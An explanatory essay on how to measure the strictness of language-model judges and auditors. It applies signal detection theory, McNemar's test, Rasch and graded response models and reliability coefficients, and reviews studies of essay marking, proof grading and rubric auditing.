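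The rate at which auditors flag sound criteria is the least certain number, and it strongly affects what an audit's results mean. Let $d$ be the share of criteria that are defective, $r$ the auditor's recall and $q$ the share of sound criteria that it flags. The share of all criteria that it flags is then

$$f = rd + q(1-d), \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{f-q}{r-q}$$

In the MoReBench audit, $f$ was 44%. Assuming a recall of 70%, the result could mean any of the following:

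| Sound criteria that the auditor flags | Criteria that are defective | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 90% |
| 20% | 48% | 76% |
| 30% | 35% | 56% |
| 40% | 13% | 21% |

The rough 11% figure for Opus 4.8 would put its audit near the top row, where nearly all the rewrites went to criteria that needed them. GPT-5.4 may flag sound criteria more often. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison of auditors, it flagged 30.8% of the criteria that models had written when prompted with the generality requirement. If most of those criteria were sound, its false-flag rate could be close to 30%, and only slightly more than half of its flags on the experts' criteria would be correct.

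## How can the strictness of an evaluator model be measured?

The number of sound criteria an auditor flags depends on how well it can tell sound criteria from defective ones and how readily it flags them. Strictness refers only to how readily it flags criteria. A careless auditor can raise as many flags as a strict one, so a measure of strictness has to separate strictness from the ability to tell sound criteria from defective ones.

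### Counting negative verdicts

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that are negative, meaning flags from an auditor or "not met" from a judge. If auditors A and B check the same 100 criteria, and A flags 54 while B flags 34, A is stricter by 20 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require knowing which criteria are actually defective.

Comparing the strictness of two evaluators is fair only if both check the same items. Thomas Eckes's Council of Europe chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) compares 18 trained raters who marked essays in an exam of German as a foreign language. Two of them gave almost the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45 on a scale from 2 to 5, but they had marked different essays. Eckes estimates that their averages would have been 3.94 and 3.15 on essays of equal quality. The rater who averaged 3.45 was much stricter but had happened to receive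 better essays.

Even on identical items, as in the comparison of auditors for MoReBench, the share of negative verdicts doesn't show whether the verdicts are right.

### Counting only the disagreements

The criteria on which A and B agree don't help to decide which of them is stricter. A paired comparison therefore looks only at the rest:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 30 | 24 |
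| **A passes** | 4 | 42 |

A and B disagree on 28 criteria, and A flags 24 of them. If they were equally strict, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 24 to 4 would then occur about once in 5,500 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

The same totals can come from different overlaps. If A and B had shared only 24 flags, A alone would have flagged 30 criteria and B alone 10. The gap would still be 20 points, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 tries. If A were simply a stricter version of B, it would flag everything B flags, so no criterion would be flagged by B alone. The more criteria B alone flags, the more the two auditors differ in what they count as a fault, and not just in how strict they are.

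In the exam data, two raters marked the same 21 essays. They gave the same mark to only five (24%), and the same rater gave the higher mark to each of the other 16. Their marks still put the essays in a similar order (a correlation of 0.66). Measures of consistency, such as this correlation, cannot detect a difference in severity. Niu, Bradley and colleagues also make this point in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*.

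Comparing two evaluators with each other also can't show that both are too strict. The stricter rater in the pair above shared 20 essays with another colleague. They agreed on 12, and their eight disagreements split five to three, so neither looks stricter. Yet the full analysis found that they were the two strictest of all 18 raters.

### Separating strictness from discernment

To find out whether A's additional flags are correct, somebody has to label the criteria. Suppose experts decide that 40 of the 100 are defective:

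| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defective criteria flagged** | 36 of 40 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| **Sound criteria flagged** | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| **Correct verdicts** | 78 | 82 |
| **d-prime** | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| **c** | −0.38 | +0.38 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions under uncertainty. The theory assumes that every criterion gives the auditor some amount of evidence of a defect. Defective criteria give more of it on average, but both kinds vary, so they overlap. The auditor flags a criterion when the evidence exceeds a threshold. D-prime measures discernment, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The other number, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. (Psychologists call c the criterion, but it has nothing to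 do with the criteria in a rubric.)

Both numbers follow from the two percentages in the table, the hit rate $H$ for defective criteria (another name for recall) and the false-alarm rate $F$ for sound ones:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below. For A, $z(0.90) = 1.282$ and $z(0.30) = -0.524$, so d-prime is 1.81 and c is −0.38. For B, $z(0.70) = 0.524$ and $z(0.10) = -1.282$, which gives the same d-prime and a c of +0.38.

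A d-prime of 1.81 means that if we pick one defective and one sound criterion at random, the defective one will look worse to the auditor about 90% of the time. A and B both have this d-prime, so they are equally good at telling defective criteria from sound ones. A is stricter, with a lower threshold for flagging criteria, so it finds eight more defects than B but also raises twelve more false flags.

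The sign of c depends on which verdict counts as the signal. A strict evaluator has a negative c if the signal is the negative verdict ("not met," for a judge) and a positive c if the signal is "met." A published c therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which verdict was treated as the signal.

### Which of the two auditors is better?

B gives more correct verdicts than A, 82 against 78, but only because most of the criteria are sound. If 60 of the 100 were defective and both auditors kept the same error rates on defective and sound criteria, A would be right 82 times and B 78 times. With 50 defective criteria, they would tie at 80. We therefore can't use accuracy on one benchmark to choose an auditor for another.

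The choice also depends on how bad each error is. A misses 4 defects and raises 18 false flags, while B misses 12 and raises 6. A is preferable only if a missed defect is more than one and a half times as costly as a false flag. More generally, if $p$ is the share of criteria that are defective, the best threshold is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false flag}}{\text{cost of a missed defect}}\right)$$

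If 40% of the criteria are defective and a false flag is as bad as a missed defect, this gives a best threshold of +0.22, which is closer to B's threshold than to A's. If a false flag is twice as bad as a missed defect, the best threshold rises to +0.61, and even B is too strict.

### How far to trust d-prime and c

A hundred labelled criteria are enough to show that A is stricter than B, but not that the two models discriminate equally well. By the usual approximation, each d-prime in the example has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so the true values could easily differ by half a point or more. The margin for c is half as large, and the two thresholds are far enough apart that sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

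Very high and very low rates also make d-prime hard to estimate. An auditor that flags none of 60 sound criteria has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which $z$ is infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged criteria and 1 to the total, so the rate becomes 0.5/61, or 0.8%. The resulting d-prime is finite, but it depends heavily on the correction.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for sound and defective criteria. If it varied 1.67 times as much for defective ones, an auditor could flag 82% of the defective criteria and 31% of the sound ones at a low threshold, and 62% and 7% at a higher one. Raising the threshold would then increase its d-prime from 1.4 to 1.8, even though its ability to tell defective criteria from sound ones had not changed.

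In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal variation of this kind in three small language models, in every condition tested. The models were answering factual questions, not auditing, but there is little reason to assume that auditors are free of it. The remedy is to collect graded verdicts, for example by asking the auditor how confident it is or by reading the probabilities it assigns to "flag" and "pass". We can then directly estimate how often the auditor rates a defective criterion as worse than a sound one, without choosing a threshold.

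### The same model with a different prompt

So far, A and B have been auditors rather than models. The difference matters because the same model can be strict with one prompt and lenient with another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Laubrock kept the texts the same but added a sentence to some prompts saying that about 20% of them were AI-generated, and to others saying that about 80% were.

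Between the two statements, c moved by 1.19 on average. It moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI" when the stated share was higher. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share, so c could not move. D-prime changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Swapping the order of the two options in the prompt moved c by 0.78 on average. One model called 89% of the short chat messages AI-generated with one order and none of them with the other.

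If a new prompt lowered B's threshold by 1.19 and left its discernment unchanged, B would flag about 38 of the 40 defective criteria and 28 of the 60 sound ones. It would then raise 66 flags instead of 34, making it stricter than A. A prompt could plausibly have this effect if it includes a passing remark that experts often write overly narrow criteria, because that is close to a statement that defects are common.

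The size of the shift won't carry over directly, because these models were small and most of them did the task badly. But the result gives good reason to treat strictness as a property of a model together with its prompt, so a statement such as "model X is a strict auditor" is incomplete without the prompt it was given.

Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, can also matter. Cacioli found that raising the temperature moved the threshold but also changed how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was partly because the models gave different answers at different temperatures. The effect may be smaller for judges, since the response they assess is fixed, but a comparison of strictness should still keep the temperature constant.

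### Putting many judges on one scale

D-prime and c need labels for every item, and both describe one evaluator at a time. The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to compare human raters, needs no labels and handles many evaluators together. For yes/no verdicts it is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j$$

where $P$ is the probability that judge $j$ finds that response $n$ meets criterion $i$. The left side is the log-odds of "met". On the right are the quality of the response ($\theta_n$), the difficulty of the criterion ($\beta_i$) and the strictness of the judge ($\alpha_j$), all in the same unit, the logit.

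Take a response with a quality of 1.5 and two criteria, an easy one with a difficulty of −1.5 and a hard one with +1.5. For a judge of average strictness, the log-odds are 1.5 + 1.5 − 0 = 3 on the easy criterion, which is a probability of 95%. The other cases follow in the same way:

| | Lenient judge (−1) | Average judge (0) | Strict judge (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy criterion** | 98% | 95% | 88% |
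| **Hard criterion** | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The strict judge is one logit stricter than the average judge on both criteria, but its pass rate is 7 points lower on the easy criterion and 23 points lower on the hard one. Another weakness of plain pass rates is therefore that the same two judges can look almost equally strict on a benchmark where most criteria are easy, and very different on a harder one.

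For auditors, the criterion under review replaces the response, and the rules of the standard replace the criteria. The model then estimates how sound each criterion is, how demanding each rule is and how strict each auditor is.

#### Where is zero?

Adding one logit to the quality of every response and to the strictness of every judge would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The verdicts alone therefore can't be used to locate the scale's zero point, so the analyst has to choose one, usually by setting the average strictness of the judges to zero.

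When the average strictness is set to zero, a judge's value depends on which other judges are in the study. Suppose three judges have values of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. If a very lenient fourth judge joins them at −2, the average falls to −0.5, and resetting it to zero raises all four values by 0.5. The judge that was at 0 is now at +0.5, although its verdicts haven't changed. To keep values comparable between studies, analysts can use an anchor set, which is a fixed set of items with human verdicts. If the human verdicts define zero, a positive value means that a judge is stricter than people are, whichever other models are in the study.

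#### Why the judges need shared items

If one judge scores only system A's responses and another scores only system B's, lower scores for A may mean that its responses are worse or that its judge is stricter. No statistical method can determine which from these scores alone. To separate the two, a statistical model needs links between judges, meaning items that more than one judge has scored.

The links between raters can be indirect and few. In the German exam, two raters marked each essay, which left the raters in three separate groups with no essays in common. One rater therefore marked two additional essays from each of the other 17 raters' sets, which was enough to put all 18 on one scale. With language models, the obvious design is to have every judge score every response, since additional verdicts are easy to collect. Missing links are more likely when comparing judges across published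 benchmarks that share no responses.

On the exam, the most lenient and most severe raters differed by 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range among the essay writers. All of the raters were trained specialists who worked under supervision.

#### What the model assumes

The Rasch model gives each response a single level of quality and each judge a single level of strictness across all criteria, but the exam raters' strictness varied by criterion. In about 19% of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, the rater was clearly stricter or more lenient than usual, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Language models could easily vary in the same way, for instance by being strict about tone and lenient about safety. Analysts can add a term for each combination of judge and criterion, but then no single number sums up how strict a judge is.

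The model also assumes that verdicts are independent. According to the Council of Europe chapter, results look more precise than they are when raters influence one another. Language models that judge separately don't confer, but they often make the same mistakes, which probably has a similar effect.

It also assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to differences in quality. Fit statistics, which compare the actual verdicts with the model's predictions, can reveal judges that aren't. Niu and colleagues advise checking both the fit and the links before interpreting any judge's severity.

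A Rasch value for strictness doesn't show whether the judge is right. A judge at +1 may be too strict, or it may be the only one applying the criteria correctly while the others are too lenient. Determining which is true requires comparing the judges' scores with trusted labels.

### Judges that give marks

Many judges give a mark from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no, and they can be strict about some marks and not others. The graded response model allows for this with a separate threshold for every mark. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to study how judges react to small changes in their prompt, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. For a judge with prompt version $p$, the probability of a mark of $k$ or higher is

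$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta - b_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the response, $b_{pk}$ is the threshold for mark $k$, and $a_p$ is the discrimination, which measures how sharply the marks change with quality.

Suppose two judges both have a discrimination of 1.5 and need a quality of 0 to award a 4, but the first needs a quality of 1 to award a 5 and the second needs a quality of 2. For a response with a quality of 1, both have an 82% chance of awarding at least a 4, but the first has a 50% chance of awarding a 5 and the second only 18%. The second judge is stricter only about awarding a 5, which a single value for strictness would not show.

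The discrimination matters even for yes/no verdicts. A response two logits above the threshold passes 95% of the time if the discrimination is 1.5, but only 65% of the time if it is 0.3. A judge with such a low value fails many good responses and passes many bad ones, because its verdicts barely depend on quality. If most of the responses are good, a Rasch analysis could wrongly make such a judge look strict.

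Choi and colleagues give each version of a prompt its own thresholds and discrimination but assume that response quality stays the same. If the thresholds rise after a harmless edit, the edit has made the judge stricter. They don't use this method for thorough rewording, which they think "effectively constitute[s] a new measurement instrument" and needs a separate test.

Comparing thresholds between different judges is harder because some judges don't use the whole scale. A judge that gives only 3, 4 or 5 has two thresholds to estimate, while one that gives every mark from 1 to 5 has four. Choi and colleagues compare the estimated qualities of the responses instead. They conclude that a judge is systematically more lenient or stricter than people if its estimates have about the same range as those from human ratings but are shifted away from them.

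This comparison may miss part of the difference. The estimation starts by assuming that quality averages about zero. If a judge marks everything lower, higher thresholds can explain its marks just as well as lower quality can, so much of its strictness may end up in the thresholds, which the comparison leaves out. The distance also has no sign, so it doesn't show in which direction the judge deviates. It seems safer to measure strictness by analysing all the judges together on the same responses, with one shared estimate of quality and separate thresholds for each judge.

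### Why consistent verdicts can hide errors

Benchmark developers often have no labels and no second judge, and it is tempting to report a reliability coefficient in their place. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures whether responses that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. For $K$ criteria with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is approximately

$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

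Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what this reveals about a judge. The test used answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu built each answer from a random subset of the elements and often filled the gaps with similar sentences that made a different claim, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the 210 answers and gave usable verdicts for 180.

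KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Someone who read 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge would have to say the same of a judge that never errs. Conversely, the near-perfect match hides a clear bias. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. The published figures work out at 84 false accepts and a single false reject. With "not met" as the signal, that is a d-prime of about 4.3 and a c of about +0.9, so this judge is discerning but lenient. (Both values rest on that one false reject, so they are rough.)

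KR-20 can't detect the direction of errors because it depends only on how the verdicts vary together. A judge that got every yes-or-no verdict wrong would have the same KR-20 as a perfect judge.

KR-20 depends on the set of answers being judged. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality. Repeated mistakes can also raise it. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47, but they clustered in particular questions and answers, which made the verdicts look more consistent.

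Zhu similarly objects that a rule used by Choi and colleagues can pass or fail the same judge depending on how much the responses vary in quality. Choi and colleagues calculate reliability by dividing the variance in estimated quality by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the estimates, and they take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model may be unfit to judge. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.3. If the variance is 0.9, the reliability is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75, and the judge passes. If the responses are more similar and the variance is 0.4, the reliability is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and the judge fails.

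Reporting false accepts and false rejects for each criterion avoids these problems, though it requires labels for at least part of the material. It can also show which criteria cause the most errors. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove almost a third of the errors.

### Why a strict auditor can raise scores

A strict judge lowers scores by giving fewer responses credit, but a strict auditor raises them when it flags a criterion as too narrow, because the criterion then becomes easier to meet.

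We can return to auditors A and B to see how much difference this makes. Suppose the 100 criteria have equal weight, and the 40 defective ones are too narrow. Suppose also that responses meet the sound criteria 80% of the time and the defective ones 50% of the time. Rewriting a defective criterion raises its pass rate to 80%. Rewriting a sound one loosens it needlessly and raises its pass rate to 95%.

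| | No audit | Perfect audit | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points from defective criteria** | 20.0 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| **Points from sound criteria** | 48.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 48.9 |
| **Score** | 68.0 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 77.3 |

The strict auditor produces a score 4.2 points higher than the lenient one, although they are equally discerning. Its score is also above the correct 80, even though it leaves four defects in place, because needless rewrites add 2.7 points. With the lenient auditor, B, needless rewrites add only 0.9 points, but the twelve defects it misses keep the score too low. In contrast, a judge that is one logit stricter would lower the pass rate on the perfectly audited rubric from 80% to about 60%.

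A's score is closer to the correct one than B's, partly because A's two kinds of error happen to offset each other. The 18 criteria A loosened for no reason are still worse than before.

Whether a strict auditor is the cautious choice therefore depends on which mistake one wants to avoid. It is cautious if the main worry is that narrow criteria deny credit to good responses. A lenient auditor makes fewer needless changes, so it is more cautious for someone who wants to be sure that a rise in scores is genuine. Zhu and Lazar concluded that models reason better than their MoReBench scores had suggested. The strictest of the three auditors was the least cautious choice for them, because additional false flags would push the scores toward that conclusion.

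Whether a strict auditor raises or lowers scores depends on what happens to the criteria it flags. If the auditor looks for criteria that are too easy to satisfy, as in systems that search for ways to exploit a rubric, a strict one lowers scores because its rewrites make those criteria harder. Removing flagged criteria raises the average score if they were harder to meet than the rest and lowers it if they were easier. The flag rate alone is therefore not enough to predict whether scores will rise or fall.

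## How much do evaluator models differ in strictness, and does it last?

The 20-point gap between auditors A and B was an invented example. The most detailed evidence on how much real models differ in strictness comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four developers mark 2,377 student essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection with two human marks per essay. Each model marked every essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

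### Twelve judges, the same essays

An ENEM essay receives 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, so the maximum is 1,000. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Average difference from the human mark | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
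| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and strictest judges are 219 points apart, more than a full step on every competency. Yet all 12 correlations with human marks lie between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by its correlation would see little difference between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6.

On the English essays, all 11 remaining judges were stricter than the human raters on all four sets. The most lenient and strictest judges differed by 15 to 33% of the score range, depending on the set, while the two trained humans differed by about 1%. On the first set, where marks run from 1 to 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked about two points lower than the humans.

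This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the strictest and most lenient of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two raters. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and by that measure the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pair. But one pair of raters per set is weak evidence of how much trained people differ. In the German exam described earlier, two of the 18 trained raters were about a quarter of the scale apart.

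The Portuguese human marks are an imperfect reference because they come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who marked each essay. The study therefore can't establish that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too strict, but the 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on the human marks. The study is also a preprint by a single author, who controlled the record that dates the pre-registration.

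Strictness may also depend on the quality of the essay. Judges gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than the humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some that the human marked too low by mistake, and any second marker would tend to mark those higher. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges were relatively stricter with better essays on two of the four sets. The pattern was absent on one of the other sets and reversed on the last.

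### What changes a judge's strictness?

All five changes of model version that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average mark on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain:

| Change | Shift in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

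The shifts have no consistent direction, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next, its average would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. Because the judges all ran on one hosting platform, part of a shift could come from the software that serves the model.

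Rewording the rubric changed the order of the eleven judges by strictness more in English than in Portuguese. In English, the rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's tau) was 0.56, which corresponds to about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges changing places. In Portuguese, it was 0.89, or about 3 pairs.

Changing only the form of the rubric, from five separate marks to one overall mark, shifted the strictness of some judges by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human marks. That is roughly 140 points, as much as the largest change between versions.

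Temperature hardly affected strictness. No judge's average moved by more than 9 points between temperatures of 0 and 0.7. But temperature accounted for between 38% and all of the variation when the same judge marked the same essay again, so it affects how repeatable a judge's marks are much more than how strict they are.

### Predictions that failed

Correcting for strictness did not reliably change Sunkavalli's ranking of judges by their agreement with humans. Sunkavalli had expected strictness to distort this ranking, which was based on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that falls when a judge marks everything too low. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset on half of the essays, removed it from the marks on the other half and compared the rankings before and after. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, and assigning the corrections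 to the judges at random could produce reversals of up to about 0.107.

This null result makes large reversals unlikely, but the test could have missed small ones. It could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, which is a wide margin given that all the judges' kappas lay between 0.18 and 0.38. The result also applies only to the ranking of the judges, not to the ranking of the students or systems they mark.

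The data refuted another prediction, that drift would be silent, meaning that an update would change a judge's strictness but not its agreement with humans. Agreement clearly changed as well in four of the five version changes, and the fifth was inconclusive. For example, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Someone who tracked only agreement would probably have noticed a change without knowing whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

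The judges also did not reach human accuracy. On the English essays, Sunkavalli found that the best judge's error was smaller than the difference between the two trained raters on one set and larger on the other three. Averaging several marks from the same judge makes the result steadier but does not remove the judge's offset.

Sunkavalli also tested for halo, the tendency to let one overall impression influence several separate marks. The planned comparison suggested that judges might show more halo than trained humans, but the two groups marked different essays with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli repeated it on the same essays with the same rubrics, the judges showed less halo than the humans, so it is still unclear which group is more prone to it. Marking each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six cheaper judges. A judge that gives yes/no verdicts on a whole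 rubric in one call could have the same problem.

### Do judges also differ on yes/no criteria?

A judge can lower an essay's mark from 160 to 120 without deciding that any particular requirement is unmet. Strictness in marking essays therefore may not carry over to yes/no criteria.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models still follow several instructions at the end of a conversation, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Three judge models scored the same responses from 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge, giving an average score of 68.1%, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest, giving 61.2%. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed how the 14 models ranked.

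A response passes a task in this benchmark only if it meets every criterion, and the median task has six, so a small difference between judges on each criterion becomes a larger difference in pass rates. A judge that accepts each of six criteria 94% of the time, independently of the others, passes 69% of the tasks, while one that accepts each 92% of the time passes 61%. That two-point difference per criterion would be enough to produce a gap like the one between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 also wrote the criteria, which may help explain why it found them met more often.

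Gaps on yes/no criteria can be larger. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges differed by 15 points, and the strictest and most lenient auditors in Zhu and Lazar's comparison differed by 18 points.

These comparisons can't settle which evaluator is right, but for mathematical proofs we can compare evaluators' pass/fail verdicts with experts'. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Experts gave each proof a mark between 0 and 1, and so did seven model judges. A mark of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

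| | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proofs passed** | 74.1% | 72.2% | 90.2% |
| **Flawed proofs passed** | 38.0% | 39.6% | 74.8% |
| **Good proofs failed** | 9% | 12.3% | 2% |
| **Correct verdicts** | 82% | 79% | 74% |
| **d-prime** | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| **c** | +0.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 |

The last three rows and the rates of 9% and 2% are calculated from the published figures, with "fail" as the signal. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its two kinds of error offset each other. GPT-5.2 Pro passes slightly more proofs and is right more often. Llama 4 Maverick is almost as good as DeepSeek-V3 at telling good proofs from flawed ones but is far more lenient.

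Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the judges a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, but this had little effect. Average marks fell slightly, for example from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had not used the stricter rubric, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the judge applied it correctly, but the small drop in marks suggests that telling a judge to be strict may not achieve much. In contrast, Laubrock found that one sentence about the prevalence of AI-written texts moved the threshold a long way.

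The judges showed the same pattern of leniency when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a pass or fail instead of a mark, so findings about marks carried over to binary verdicts, at least in this task.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested how well eleven language models could decide whether answers to trivia questions were correct, a task on which people agreed almost perfectly. The models tended to be lenient and had trouble with answers that were not specific enough. Some agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers but still gave scores that differed from the human scores by more than 10 points.

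However, the best judges in that study wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of leniency. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 15% of the wrong ones. It makes four errors that are too strict and three that are too lenient, even though it is three times as likely to misjudge a wrong answer as a correct one. To compare strictness, we need error rates as well as counts.

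### Two graders of political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) illustrates how graders can agree often and still apply different standards. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, and a grader decides whether the responses are equally helpful. On a sample of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on about 92% and with Claude Opus 4.1 on about 94%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed on 85%.

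Much of the 92% agreement between GPT-5 and Claude could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six tested models had an average even-handedness score of about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree on 82%. GPT-5 and Claude could also differ in strictness despite their agreement. If GPT-5 were the more lenient grader in every disagreement, it would pass 8 percentage points more pairs than Claude.

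The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of responses that GPT-5 passed and Claude failed. In some pairs, one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In others, one side received a noticeably better argument. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic suggests that Claude gives more weight to equal substance and presentation. If so, the graders differ in what they count as a fault as well as in how strict they are.

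The two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across the tested models. Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the grader. This conclusion is reasonable for the broad comparison between models, but the correlation is not evidence that the graders are equally strict. One model scoring far below the rest can also raise the correlation considerably.

### Is a strict model strict on every task?

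In Sunkavalli's data, a judge's strictness on the Portuguese essays did not predict its strictness on the English ones well. Of the 11 judges that marked both, Llama 3.3 was the most lenient in Portuguese but the fifth strictest in English. Sonnet 4.6 went from strictest in Portuguese to sixth strictest in English, while Nova Lite was second strictest in both. The rank correlation between the two strictness rankings, calculated from the published averages, is 0.32. The language, rubric, writers and human raters all differ between the two collections, so nobody can tell which caused the change.

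Strictness varied even among the English sets. Qwen3 32B was the most lenient judge on one set, where it scored 1% of the range below the humans, but the fifth strictest on another, where it scored 32% of the range below them.

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, found similar changes between aspects of the same texts. Ten models and two certified human raters marked 120 texts that 30 students had written in Chinese. Besides an overall mark, each text received marks for completing the task, delivery and use of language. The Rasch analysis gave these values for strictness in logits (higher is stricter):

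| Rater | Task completion | Delivery | Language use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.30 | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| ChatGPT 4o | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.40 |
| OpenAI o1 | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 | +0.38 | +1.03 | +1.06 |

DeepSeek V3 was the most lenient model on task completion but the second strictest on language use. The two values differ by 0.84, and each has a standard error of 0.11, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the change. o1 was strict on all three criteria. Overall marks also varied by task. ChatGPT 3.5 gave the highest average of all 12 raters for one email exercise and one of the three lowest for the other.

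The models' average overall marks spanned about 18% of the scale, which is within Sunkavalli's range for English essays. The two human raters were about 7% apart, much further than the rater pairs in ASAP. But the study covered only 30 students and its models have since been superseded, so these figures are weak evidence about any current model. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), warns against using the results to rank models.

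Some models also look strict in one study and lenient in another. Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the flawed proofs, but it was the strictest of 11 judges on one set of English essays. Opus 4.6 was the third strictest of 12 on the Portuguese essays and the most lenient of three on the criteria that Xu and colleagues used. Each comparison included different judges, so these ranks don't measure how much a model's own strictness changed. They do show that a model's rank on one benchmark can be a misleading guide to its rank on another.

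In *QEDBENCH*, the same judge could be too harsh in one field and too generous in another. DeepSeek-V3 marked proofs 0.14 below the experts in complex analysis and 0.20 above them in its most lenient field. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the harshness in complex analysis to the experts being willing to accept proofs that leave out routine steps.

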